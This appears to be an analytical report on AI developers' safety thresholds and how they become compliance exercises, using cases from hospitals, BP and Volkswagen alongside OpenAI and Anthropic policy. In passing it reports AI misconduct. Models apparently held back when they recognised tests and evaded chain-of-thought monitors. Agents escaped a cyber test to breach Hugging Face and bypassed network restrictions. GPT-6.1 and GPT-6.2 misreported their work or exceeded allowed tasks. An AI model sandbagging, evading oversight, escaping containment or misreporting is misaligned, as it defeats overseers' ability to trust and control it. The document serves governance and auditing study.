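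Margins that are the same multiple of task length can give different amounts of warning. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks that take people 2 minutes are nearly as hard for AI as tasks that take 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A developer should check how hard the tasks inside its margin are for AI, since a model could cross the margin very quickly if they are all about equally hard.

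Sometimes the calculation will put the action level below what the developer's current model can do. The developer then has to act now, unless it can shorten the delay. In the first example, installing the safeguards in advance would shorten the delay by three months, which would raise the action level by 7.6 points at 1.9 times the earlier pace of progress.

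## How a target becomes a compliance exercise

A developer can test its model carefully, meet its own target and still be no safer than before. The target has then become a compliance benchmark that the company meets for the sake of meeting it. AI developers have published targets for only about three years, so most of the evidence on how this happens comes from older fields.

English hospitals are the best-studied case. Between 2001 and 2005, the government rated hospital and ambulance organisations from zero to three stars, largely on whether they met a few key targets, and managers of the worst performers could lose their jobs. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) collects evidence of both improvement and cheating under this system.

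### Effort stops at the line

One target required emergency departments to deal with nearly all patients within four hours. Bevan and Hood report that the share of patients who stayed longer fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% in the spring of 2004. The target gave staff little reason to finish with a patient after two hours rather than three hours and fifty minutes, and many patients left just before the deadline. When results cluster just inside a limit like this, it is a sign that people are working to the target.

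A target that produces such a cluster can still be useful. In *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2018) compared actual waiting times with an estimate of what they would have been without the target. They found that affected patients waited about 20 minutes less and that their death rate fell by about 14%. Doctors also ordered more tests and admitted more people to hospital, so the target distorted some decisions while probably saving lives. A cluster that stays in the same place year after year is more worrying.

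Anthropic's uplift results of 1.82 and 1.97 look a little like a cluster just below the warning level of 2, but two results from small trials can't establish a pattern. To check for one, an auditor would need to see every trial the company had run, including any it did not publish.

The remedy is a duty to keep reducing risk even after meeting the threshold, as under the ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable") principle. Suppose a developer allows one dangerous answer per 1,000 requests, measures a rate of 0.9 per 1,000, and knows of a filter that would lower it to 0.3. The developer would have to install the filter or explain in writing why the cost is too high.

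This duty is harder to audit than a number because nobody can say in advance when a company has done enough. It can also burden legitimate users. OpenAI expects the safety checks on its Astra model to slow, pause or stop some legitimate work, including defensive cybersecurity work. A yearly list of the measures a company considered and rejected, with reasons, would give an auditor something to check without requiring the company to adopt every measure.

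### The score improves but safety does not

On 23 March 2005, an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 people and injured about 180. The refinery's recorded injury rate in 2004 was well below the industry average, even though three workers died there that year. A panel led by former US Secretary of State James Baker examined all five of BP's American refineries and concluded in 2007 that BP had mistaken falling injury rates for evidence that it was controlling the risk of fires, leaks and explosions.

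Injury rates mostly count common accidents such as falls and cuts. A refinery can prevent many of these with better boots and handrails while its pressure vessels and alarms deteriorate. BP's figures could therefore be accurate and still be almost useless for judging the chance of an explosion. An AI developer would make the same mistake if it treated a falling rate of rude or inaccurate answers as evidence about the risk of its model helping someone make biological weapons.

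Volkswagen's emissions figures were misleading for a different reason. Its diesel cars contained software that recognised the official laboratory test and reduced pollution only during the test. Researchers at West Virginia University, working with the International Council on Clean Transportation, tested three diesel cars on ordinary roads and published the results in 2014. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides, and another 5 to 20 times. The third car, a BMW, mostly complied.

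Scores can also diverge from real performance without illegal software. The same council found that new European cars produced about 9% more carbon dioxide on the road than in the official test in 2001, and about 42% more in 2015. The official average fell from about 170 grams per kilometre to 120 over that period, or 29%. Adjusted for the gap, it fell from about 185 grams to 170, or only 8%. The visible sign of this divergence is a widening gap between the official score and an independent measure of the same thing.

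A model might recognise a test without any engineer intending it to. According to thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising evaluations than GPT-6 Astra. It was also better in some tests at evading monitors that read its chain of thought. High-level biology tests showed a slight decline in ability, while an outside group, Sequitur Research, found large improvements. thezvi suspects that the model held back when it recognised a test. The tests may instead have measured different skills, but nobody would have noticed the conflict if only one organisation had tested the model.

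Using several indicators is therefore one remedy, and its main drawback is false alarms. If a developer runs five independent tests, each with a 5% chance of wrongly flagging a safe model, at least one will flag a safe model about 23% of the time (1 − 0.95⁵). Requiring all five to agree would nearly eliminate false alarms but would miss many dangerous models. A reasonable compromise is to let any one test trigger a closer investigation and to decide beforehand which results require stronger safeguards.

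Undisclosed tests are another remedy. Bevan and Hood suggested making assessment less predictable so that managers could not prepare for one known measure. OpenAI did something similar to check Astra's hacking ability. Astra scored 100% on the ExploitBench test, but OpenAI was concerned that the answers might have been in its training data, so it built an internal version from 20 serious vulnerabilities that had become public more recently.

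A secret test is hard for outsiders to check, and it loses value as questions leak or developers learn what it contains. If it is replaced often, results from different years become harder to compare. Results from realistic tests also vary more. When the European Union introduced road tests for new diesel models in 2017, it at first let cars emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit for nitrogen oxides, partly because road measurements vary more. A developer that adopts more realistic tests should expect similar pressure for a looser limit.

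### Estimates are bent to fall below the limit

English ambulance services had to reach 75% of the most urgent calls within eight minutes. Bevan and Hood cite evidence that about a third of the services "corrected" response times to bring them under eight minutes. Classification was also a weak point, since the share of calls that a service logged as most urgent ranged from under 10% to over 50%. Government auditors found that nine hospital organisations had improperly adjusted their waiting lists, affecting nearly 6,000 patient records.

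A risk estimate is easier to adjust to meet a target than a recorded time, because nobody has to falsify anything. Suppose a risk model multiplies the probabilities of five steps and gives a result 50% above the company's limit. If the assessors lower each probability by 8%, the result falls by about a third and lands just under the limit. Each change would look trivial compared with the real uncertainty, and the assessors might sincerely believe that all five were justified.

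The sign of a compliance exercise is a series of downward changes after the first total came out too high. If five honest corrections were independent and equally likely to raise or lower the total, all five would lower it only one time in 32.

A company should keep its first estimate and have outside evaluators review every later change. The evaluators need enough access to disagree with the company and enough freedom to say so in public. Stelling and colleagues found that none of the 12 safety frameworks they scored included a promise not to interfere with outsiders' findings.

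OpenAI has since gone further than those frameworks. On 16 November 2026, it signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire to assess its models from inside the company, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo will have six people there for four months to examine whether models could secretly work against the company and whether its safeguards would detect it.

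OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but may not request a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. thezvi welcomes the programme but objects that it falls short of Sam Altman's September pledge to give evaluators the same access as employees.

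Outside evaluators need time, staff and confidential information, some of which the company has good reasons to protect. Giving evaluators the right to report when the company refuses them information is a sensible compromise because it shows readers where evidence is missing. Four months is short, though. Evaluators who want another contract may also hesitate to criticise the company, which would be less of a problem if a regulator or industry fund chose and paid them.

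### Dangers without a target get less attention

Bristol Eye Hospital met its waiting-time target for new patients partly by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, for which there was no target. Bevan and Hood report that at least 25 patients lost some vision over two years as a result. For an AI developer, the sign of this problem is harm in areas its indicators don't cover.

It is less clear how often targets cause such neglect. *Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care* (Propper, Sutton and colleagues, 2010) compared England with Scotland, which did not adopt the same regime of targets and sanctions. It found that waiting times fell in England without hospitals diverting effort from less closely monitored care or patients leaving hospital in worse health. The Bristol case shows that serious neglect can occur in one hospital without appearing in national figures.

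Developers can follow their AI frameworks and still neglect many risks. Of the 12 frameworks that Stelling and colleagues scored, nine covered only two to four kinds of risk, and almost all scored zero for having a process to discover new ones. Ziosi and colleagues report that most organisations don't systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems.

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped during a cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The test was in an area that OpenAI had not monitored well. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company had concentrated its monitoring on its most advanced training runs and on models its employees were using. It had not monitored every run in which a model used tools.

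OpenAI later concluded from retrospective tests that the safeguards on its commercial products would have prevented the breach, but it had not applied them where the harm began. Its framework requires it to minimise risks during development once a model reaches the "Critical" level, whether or not it plans to release the model. In July, it had not yet rated any model that high.

The remedy is to compare the company's targets with its incidents and near misses, and add a test for anything the targets missed. After the breach, OpenAI gave its models the hardest tasks from the same cyber test and checked whether they tried to attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing the assigned task. OpenAI reported that, without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 56% of the tests and GPT-6 Astra in none.

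That is a striking improvement on the behaviour that caused the breach, but it is weaker evidence about other behaviour, since a company may train away the cause of one accident without preventing others. Reviewing incidents also means waiting for something to go wrong, and it takes investigators away from other work. A company should avoid making the number of incidents a target, because staff could then meet it by reporting fewer.

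### Companies promise only what they already do

A borrower that issues a sustainability-linked bond chooses its own target and pays extra interest if it misses. The extra interest is commonly a quarter of a percentage point, or €2.5 million a year on a €1 billion bond. The borrower can avoid it by improving its performance or by choosing an easy target.

Many seem to have chosen easy targets. In 2022, Bloomberg examined more than 100 of these bonds, worth almost €70 billion, and found that most had climate targets that were weak, irrelevant or already met. The Climate Bonds Initiative, a non-profit, reported in 2024 that only about 14% by value were in line with the Paris climate goals. Both had to judge what counts as ambitious, so the exact shares are debatable.

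Enel, an Italian energy company, promised to emit no more than 148 grams of greenhouse gases per kilowatt-hour in 2023. It emitted 160 and had to pay more interest. If it had promised 170 grams, it would have paid no extra interest for the same emissions. AI developers have a similar incentive to set lenient thresholds, because California penalises them for breaking their own frameworks but not for how lenient their thresholds are.

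The visible signs of a compliance exercise are targets that the company already met when it adopted them and commitments worded too loosely to break. Stelling and colleagues found that most developers used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major decisions such as pausing development. Some of this wording reflects real technical uncertainty. OpenAI keeps its legal-compliance framework separate from its older framework. The separation may be for convenience, but it could let a company keep its more ambitious promises in the framework that is harder to enforce.

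Publishing the margin between each target and the measured result would make weak targets easier to spot. If a company's target allows dangerous answers to 1% of requests but the company measures 0.2%, readers can see that the target is five times the measured rate. They can also see that the company is doing better than it promised, so setting a cautious target does less damage to its reputation.

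Publication has two drawbacks. Attackers may learn which safeguards are weakest, although a company can reduce this risk by publishing broad ranges and giving the exact figures to an auditor. Also, if regulators tighten the target whenever performance improves, managers may hold back improvements to keep next year's target easy. Bevan and Hood call this a ratchet effect. A company can limit it by committing in advance to when it will review the target and what evidence it will use.

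### Vague thresholds and the rating of Astra

Many AI thresholds are worded loosely enough for developers to avoid crossing them. Stelling and colleagues found that eight of the 12 frameworks scored 10% or less for quantitative capability thresholds, and that most relied on undefined terms such as "meaningful uplift". In April 2026, Anthropic rejected the literal reading of one of its own biological thresholds. A company that can do this can also choose an interpretation that suits its launch plans.

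OpenAI's Critical threshold for cyber capability is just as open to interpretation, because it doesn't name a test or a score. OpenAI explained in August that a model meets the threshold if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal.

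OpenAI described two expert-led assessments of Astra, one on a hardened browser and one on a hardened operating system. In the browser, Astra broke out of the protected area and ran commands on the computer. In the operating system, it combined several flaws to gain full control from an ordinary user's account. OpenAI could have argued that two systems were not "many" and that Astra therefore fell short of the Critical threshold. It rated the model Critical anyway, which is good evidence that a company can apply a vague threshold strictly when it wants to.

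The requirement for safeguards was equally vague. OpenAI concluded that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. In OpenAI's jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and other filters might have stopped some of the answers it did give. But OpenAI had not published the refusal rate it required, so outsiders could not tell whether Astra had passed.

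### What caused OpenAI to restrict Astra

OpenAI tightened its controls soon after the Hugging Face breach, so the threshold was not the only possible cause. But the company told reporters the measures were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI described them as part of a broader tightening of standards.

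That denial is hard to accept in the case of the training pause. In its post that same day, OpenAI gave both the breach and the preliminary finding about Astra as reasons for slowing down. Two weeks later, it wrote that it had paused training after the incident to strengthen its infrastructure. Comparing which models each measure covered helps separate the two causes.

| Measure | What it covered | More likely cause |
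|---|---|---|
| Pause on research runs that could execute code or reach the internet | Frontier models generally | The breach |
| Two-week pause in reinforcement learning | Latest models intended for release | Both |
| Monitoring of training and tests that use tools | Models as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol or better | The breach, since Sol was below Critical |
| Monitoring of all other tool use | Astra | The threshold |
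| Advanced cyber features for selected testers first | Astra | Mainly the threshold |

The clearest effect of the threshold is the extra monitoring of Astra. OpenAI says this monitoring began on 7 August, when the company decided that Astra might have critical cyber capabilities. It applied to uses that the general rule for other models did not cover.

The restriction on customers is weaker evidence. OpenAI had already limited access to some cyber features for models that it rated only "High", and Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview without any cyber threshold. OpenAI might therefore have restricted Astra anyway, perhaps because it feared another embarrassing incident. The threshold's most plausible effect was to make OpenAI decide before the launch and explain its decision in public.

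OpenAI continued to restrict its most capable cyber tools in November, when it gave GPT-6 Cyber, a model specialised in finding and exploiting flaws, to a small group of vetted customers. It gave the model a Critical rating, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. The model had helped to develop working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, 588 of them previously unknown. OpenAI planned to extend access within weeks to all approved customers of its programme for authorised security work. An auditor should ask what evidence about the vetting justified that expansion, because a restriction that loosens on a fixed schedule may soon offer little protection.

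The threshold also doesn't bind the company's leaders. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the Safety Advisory Group's advice on what safeguards a model needs. In the Astra case, the leaders were willing to act on the threshold in August 2026, but the breach had just made the danger vivid, so the case is weaker evidence of what they would do without a recent breach.

### What caused OpenAI to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

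On 28 September, OpenAI cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model sometimes misreported what it had done and went beyond the tasks it was allowed to do. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

No published capability threshold explains OpenAI's decision to scrap the GPT-6.1 Astra launch. OpenAI's framework covers dangerous abilities, but the model failed on honesty and obedience. It did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, which press reports did not name, according to Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*. OpenAI may have had a firm internal pass mark, or its managers may have judged the results not good enough.

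Outside pressure was unusually strong that month. An OpenAI model had accessed an Australian health database, Altman had publicly supported slower AI development, and the company had just suspended much of its work with tools after another agent bypassed its network restrictions. But the cancellation also had a commercial cost because it came a day before OpenAI's annual developer conference. A company interested only in appearances could have released the model with a reassuring statement.

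OpenAI also faced a technical trade-off. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that GPT-6.1 was better than its predecessor at finishing difficult tasks without giving up. The same persistence could lead it to use outside tools when that was unsafe. The test results probably did cause OpenAI to pull the launch, with outside pressure making the company less willing to overlook them.

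The next release makes the bar harder to understand. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, just before Anthropic's stock market debut and while OpenAI was raising money at a $1.25 trillion valuation, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). GPT-6.2 performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. But it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work, according to OpenAI's account, quoted by thezvi.

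Honest reporting was one of the two areas in which GPT-6.1 had fallen short. GPT-6.2 may have been much better than GPT-6.1 but still slightly worse than GPT-6. OpenAI may also have lowered the pass mark, or allowed good results elsewhere to compensate. Readers could have ruled out both of these less flattering explanations if OpenAI had published the pass mark before the tests. OpenAI deserves credit for disclosing the weakness. Its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) devotes a section to "blocker deception".

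OpenAI may be moving towards clearer requirements. In September, it argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. By November, it was requiring a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, and another before the model reached customers. Each review gives the company another chance to stop, but a review without a fixed criterion can become a formality.

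### Questions for an auditor

An auditor should ask for records from before each decision, since a company can easily write a convincing explanation afterwards.

| Question | Sign of a working target | Sign of an empty one |
|---|---|---|
| What did the company do because of the target? | A dated delay, restriction or expense | Every launch went ahead as planned |
| How did the company perform on the day it adopted the target? | It had to improve to meet the target | It already met the target easily |
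| What did all the tests show, including repeated and abandoned ones? | Results keep improving after passing | Results stay just inside the line, and failed runs are missing |
| Do independent or undisclosed tests agree with the official score? | Any gap is small, or the company has explained it | The gap grows with each model |
| How did the risk estimate change after the first draft? | Changes go both ways, with evidence for each | Every change lowers the total |
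| Would the target's tests have caught last year's incidents? | Mostly, and the company added tests for the rest | No, and the tests are the same |
| Which safeguards did the company add while it was already below the line? | Several, with reasons for those it rejected | None |
| Who can overrule a failed test, and how often have they? | Named people outside the product team, with written reasons | Product managers, with no record |

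One bad answer isn't conclusive. A company whose launches have all gone ahead as planned may have built its safeguards early, and if so, its budgets and engineering records should show the work. OpenAI could answer the first question well by citing the extra monitoring of Astra, which it can date and link to a threshold written beforehand. For GPT-6.1, the auditor would need to see the pass mark as it stood before the tests and check whether OpenAI applied the same one to GPT-6.2.

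## Writing the threshold down and revising it

An auditor can answer most of those questions only if the developer wrote its threshold down before it tested the model. A usable statement covers the danger, the measure, the value, the test conditions, the safety margin, the required action and its deadline, who decides, what the developer will disclose, and how it can revise the statement.

Most published thresholds describe the danger but don't specify a measure or a value, so two careful people could test the same model and disagree about whether it had crossed the threshold.

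### A specimen for cyber misuse

Alder is an invented company that offers its model to the public but keeps the weights private. It is well behind the leading developers. Its best model completes an average of eight of the 32 steps in the network attack.

| Part | Alder's statement | Reason for the numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Danger | Criminals use our model for ransomware attacks on large companies, adding more than $1 billion of harm a year | 1% of the $100 billion that Anterola and colleagues assume these attacks cost without AI |
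| Measure | Average steps and full completions on the 32-step network attack | 32 is the length of the test, which has published results for other companies' models |
| Value | Stop line: one full completion in 59 attempts | 59 attempts without a completion support a success rate below 5%, which corresponds to $1 billion |
| Test conditions | Safeguards off, 100 million tokens per attempt, an outside tester, every four weeks and before each release | The budget matches published results; at $5 per million tokens, a round costs about $30,000, cheap enough to repeat every four weeks |
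| Safety margin | Preparation line: an average of 12 steps | 22 steps, minus 8 for progress and 2 for measurement error |
| Action and deadline | At the preparation line, install filters, identity checks and monitoring within four weeks. At the stop line, restrict the model to vetted customers within 24 hours | Installation takes four weeks; a rehearsal of the restriction took 19 hours |
| Decision-maker | The chief risk officer, whom only the board can overrule, in writing | None needed |
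| Disclosure | Publish the attempts, completions and average steps within 30 days of each test | The US states allow 30 days for publishing a changed framework, so staff have one deadline to remember |
| Revision rule | Review every three months. Tighten at once. Loosen only with an outside reviewer's consent and 30 days' public notice, and only for models whose training starts later. The statement expires after 12 months, and new public releases stop until Alder renews it | At one step a week, models gain 13 steps between reviews; 30 days gives outsiders time to object; the best score on Cybench rose from about 60% to 93% within a year |

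The 5% figure comes from applying the harm formula to Anterola and colleagues' assumptions of 5,000 extra ransomware attempts a year and $4 million of harm per success. If 5% of the attempts succeeded, the added harm would be 5,000 × 0.05 × $4 million, or $1 billion. Alder's caution will cause false alarms, because a model that succeeds only 1% of the time has a 45% chance of completing the attack at least once in 59 attempts.

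The safety margin depends on how fast models improve. GPT-5.5 and the earlier version of Claude Mythos Preview both averaged 22 steps when they first completed the attack. OpenAI's models went from about 11 steps to 22 in the 11 weeks between GPT-5.3 Codex and GPT-5.5, or about one step a week. Alder could need eight weeks to respond, with four until the next test and four to install the safeguards, so it allows for eight steps of progress. It allows another two because its trial runs on a single model differed by that much.

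Alder can use the same formula to decide when its safeguards are good enough to resume public access. The safeguards must reduce attackers' effective access to a fraction of what it would be without them, equal to 5% divided by the model's success rate. If the upper estimate of that rate is 50%, the fraction is one tenth.

The weakest number is the 5,000 extra attempts, which is a guess. If the true figure were 10,000, a 5% success rate would mean $2 billion of added harm, and Alder would need 119 attempts without a completion to support a rate below 2.5%. The statement also covers only one kind of attack, so Alder would need a separate one for fraud and other common cybercrime.

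### How to revise a threshold

Alder's statement will go out of date. If Alder's models gained a step a week, they would reach the end of the test in about six months. But if Alder could change its numbers whenever it liked, it could raise the stop line from one completion to ten on the day a model completed the attack five times. Alder needs a rule that makes the threshold easy to improve but hard to weaken.

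| Remedy | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduled review | The company re-examines the threshold on fixed dates | It can hold the review and change nothing |
| Tightening by default | Stricter changes apply at once, while looser ones need extra steps | People may disagree about which changes are stricter |
| Outside consent to loosen | An independent reviewer must agree first | The company may abandon the policy if the reviewer refuses |
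| Published reasons | The company publishes the old text, the new text and its explanation | Explaining a change does not prevent it |
| Expiry date | Permission to release lapses unless the company renews the threshold | Renewal can become automatic |

Some companies have weakened their thresholds, but it is unclear how many. The Business Times' *If AI has a one-in-five chance of destroying us* claims that nine of the 12 leading AI companies set thresholds and then weakened them under competitive pressure. The figure may be a misreading of METR's survey, which counted nine of 12 policies that contained capability thresholds, not nine companies that had weakened them. Several cases are clear, including xAI's removal of its 5% limit on dangerous answers.

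In April 2025, OpenAI dropped persuasion and manipulation as a risk category from its own safety policy. Fortune (2025) reported that the company would stop testing models for these abilities before release and rely instead on its terms of service and on monitoring after release. The EU's rules later led OpenAI to include harmful manipulation again, in the framework it wrote for them.

### Anthropic's policy of February 2026

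According to GovAI, Anthropic promised in its first policy to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. Version 3 replaced this promise with narrower ones that depend partly on what competitors do. It also separated Anthropic's own commitments from its recommendations for the industry.

Anthropic had two main reasons. It had found its capability levels harder to judge than expected, and it had come to see safety as "a collective action problem" (quoted by Anterola and colleagues). Total risk depends on several developers, so one developer's pause might achieve little if the others carried on. In earlier versions, Anthropic had also warned that it might drop important commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones.

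The obvious criticism is that a promise to pause matters most when a developer has a lot to lose by pausing, and Anthropic removed the promise as that moment approached. Anterola and colleagues argue that when one company adopts weaker or less verifiable triggers, its competitors come under pressure to match it. Anthropic's collective-action argument is serious, but every other developer could make it too.

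Publishing reasons did not prevent this change, though it gave critics specific arguments to answer. Anthropic publishes marked-up comparisons with most new versions of its policy, but its list of versions shows none for version 3.0, the largest rewrite. Anthropic had promised that its board would approve changes, but a board has a duty to the company, so it is a poor substitute for an outside reviewer. An outside reviewer might have accepted the end of the general pause but insisted on a firmer replacement, such as a fixed minimum delay.

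Anthropic's removal of the cyber category is harder to defend, because the company hadn't settled the threshold that the May 2025 version of its policy had left open. It announced Mythos Preview six weeks later. An expiry date would have helped. If the policy had required Anthropic either to set a cyber threshold within six months or to treat new models as if they had crossed it, the company would have had to decide by November 2025.

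Anthropic had issued four further versions by July. Some of the changes clarified wording that Anthropic considered misleading, so frequent revision is not necessarily a bad sign. But an outsider who wants to know which threshold applied to a model has to match each test with the version in force when the test was run. Alder would therefore apply a looser threshold only to models whose training starts after the change.

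### When a rival has weaker safeguards

OpenAI's April 2025 framework allows the company to relax its safeguards if another developer releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risk has changed, and it must announce the adjustment. It must also judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

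The clause has a reasonable purpose. If anyone can already download an equally dangerous model, strict filters on OpenAI's own model mostly inconvenience honest users. But the conditions would still allow a large increase in risk. Suppose a developer with a similar clause answers 0.1% of dangerous requests and a rival answers 5%. The developer could relax its limit to 4.9%, 49 times as high, and still be more protective than the rival. A third company could then cite both of them to justify relaxing its own limit.

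The condition about overall risk may not stop this, because each company can argue that attackers already have another model to use. A better clause would cover only the specific ability that the rival's model offers, set an absolute minimum for safeguards, and expire after a few months unless the company shows that the rival's model is still available. A clause that depends on rivals can also be written so that it only makes safeguards stricter, as with Anthropic's promise to try to match a competitor's better ones.

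### OpenAI's changes after the Hugging Face breach

OpenAI announced stricter rules on 18 August 2026, about four weeks after it discovered the breach. It was also rewriting its framework because much of the text dated from 2023 and its models were approaching or crossing the original thresholds, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. Many research projects involving Astra or cyber capabilities remained on hold until they could meet a stricter security standard.

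This is a good argument for letting companies tighten their rules without anyone's consent. If OpenAI had needed an outside reviewer's approval, or had waited for a yearly review, its models would have kept running under rules that had just failed.

OpenAI announced many of the new rules in posts while it was still rewriting its framework. By 18 November, it was monitoring all internal uses of its models that involved tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). Relying on posts is a weakness because a company can quietly drop a practice that appears only there, and California's penalty for breaking a framework may not apply to that practice. A developer should therefore add emergency rules to its framework within a fixed period and keep them in force until it replaces them.

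Rewriting a threshold while a model is crossing it is also risky, because the company knows which wording would suit that model. OpenAI rated Astra under the existing text in September, before any revision could change the result, and other developers should make this practice a rule.

### Why a developer acting alone pays for strictness

Suppose criminals use five equally capable models to cause $10 billion of added harm a year, $2 billion with each. Safeguards that stop all misuse of one model cost its developer $500 million a year in lost sales, but 90% of the criminals they block switch to another model. If one developer acts alone, $1.8 billion of the $2 billion of harm it blocks moves to other models, so it loses $500 million in sales to prevent $200 million of harm. If all five developers act, they lose $2.5 billion in sales and prevent the full $10 billion of harm.

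The developer's own incentive is weaker still, because it bears the burden while most of the benefit goes to other people. Delay also hurts a developer more when the race is close, since six weeks is half of a three-month lead. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Anthropic postponed training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called this "very substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

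Something similar can happen inside one company. When OpenAI moved Astra to more secure systems in August, the computing power it gave to Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in a week, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. Use by other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the fall. These figures imply that total use fell by only about 2%. The restriction may well have reduced the danger from Astra, but it hardly slowed OpenAI's research overall.

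Strictness is more worthwhile when the danger comes from the developer's own systems. If OpenAI had contained its agents properly in July, that particular attack on Hugging Face would not have happened, however careless other companies were. A developer has good reason to be strict about internal testing whatever its rivals do, and more reason to seek an agreement with them about misuse by customers than about internal testing.

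### Proposals for shared limits

In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a US-led body to set standards for frontier models. Developers would at first volunteer their models for review up to 30 days before release, according to Business Standard, and Hassabis suggested that this could later become compulsory. The tests would cover cybersecurity, biological threats and attempts by models to get around their safeguards. The body would update the tests every quarter and apply them to open and closed models from any country. Models from start-ups and universities would be exempt unless they were at the frontier.

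Quarterly updates would help with outdated tests. Thirty days is enough to test the network attack but probably too short for a large trial of biological uplift. A review before release would also come too late to prevent accidents during training or internal testing, such as the Hugging Face breach.

OpenAI's proposals apply earlier, during development. In September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that company frameworks should become compulsory "safety bars for continued development". He suggested that outside auditors, governments or international bodies could enforce these bars, and hoped that companies would slow down voluntarily until the bars existed.

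OpenAI's essay *Perplexity and Intelligence* (22 November) suggests how a shared limit could work. Developers would agree not to train models beyond a certain level, measured partly by perplexity, until they had made a specific improvement in their ability to understand and monitor AI. They would then agree on the next limit. One such improvement would be a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, which the essay describes as becoming less reliable as models learn to manipulate their own reasoning and can do more without writing it out.

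On 30 November, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, endorsed this approach in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. They also called for evolving limits on how far AI exceeds human intelligence, even if it is perfectly aligned with human values. They said that the September pause in training had come at "a real competitive cost", and that OpenAI did not know whether its rivals followed comparable standards.

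OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) had already suggested a shared limit on how much AI capability could grow each year, supported by an international authority that could inspect companies. The November post is more specific about the measure but assigns no one to carry out inspections. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out that the post also omits the level of the first limit and what happens to a company that breaks it. Compared with Alder's statement, the proposal has a danger, a measure and a general action, but no value, deadline or decision-maker.

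Amodei published a competing proposal on the same day. He wants Congress to require safety thresholds and independent tests, and to let the government block unsafe models, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Developers would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor. Anthropic already waits 14 days, except for safety research. A law would do more than a voluntary agreement to keep a developer from falling behind because it slowed down alone, at least among American companies, since no competitor could gain by staying out. Representative Greg Casar considers the plan too weak and wants to ban AI that is too powerful for people to control.

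### What perplexity measures

A language model gives a probability to each token (a word or part of a word) that could come next in a text. Perplexity measures how uncertain the model is, on average, about the token that does come next, so lower is better. If the model always gives the correct token a probability of 50%, its perplexity is 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. If the probability is always 25%, its perplexity is 4.

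The formula for n tokens is:

Log-perplexity = −(1/n) × Σ ln(pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the probability the model gave the correct token at position i. Perplexity is e raised to this number. OpenAI reports log-perplexity on a sample of its internal code that it kept out of training. The last column of the table assumes OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual.

| Model or level | Log-perplexity | Perplexity |
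|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 |
| Microsoft's MAI-2 Base | 0.819 | 2.27 |
| OpenAI model that began to solve open mathematical problems | 0.76 | 2.14 |
| Range where Pachocki expects further major abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 |

This measure is attractive because developers already track it and it stays difficult for longer than most tests. Developers can also apply it to a model before they have spent months training it in particular skills.

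The largest gap in a perplexity limit is that it covers only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi notes that GPT-5.2 scored little better than GPT-4, which OpenAI released almost three years earlier. Most of the progress between the two models came from later stages of training, especially training in step-by-step reasoning. A limit on perplexity alone would have missed nearly all of that progress, and would encourage companies to put more effort into the stages it doesn't cover.

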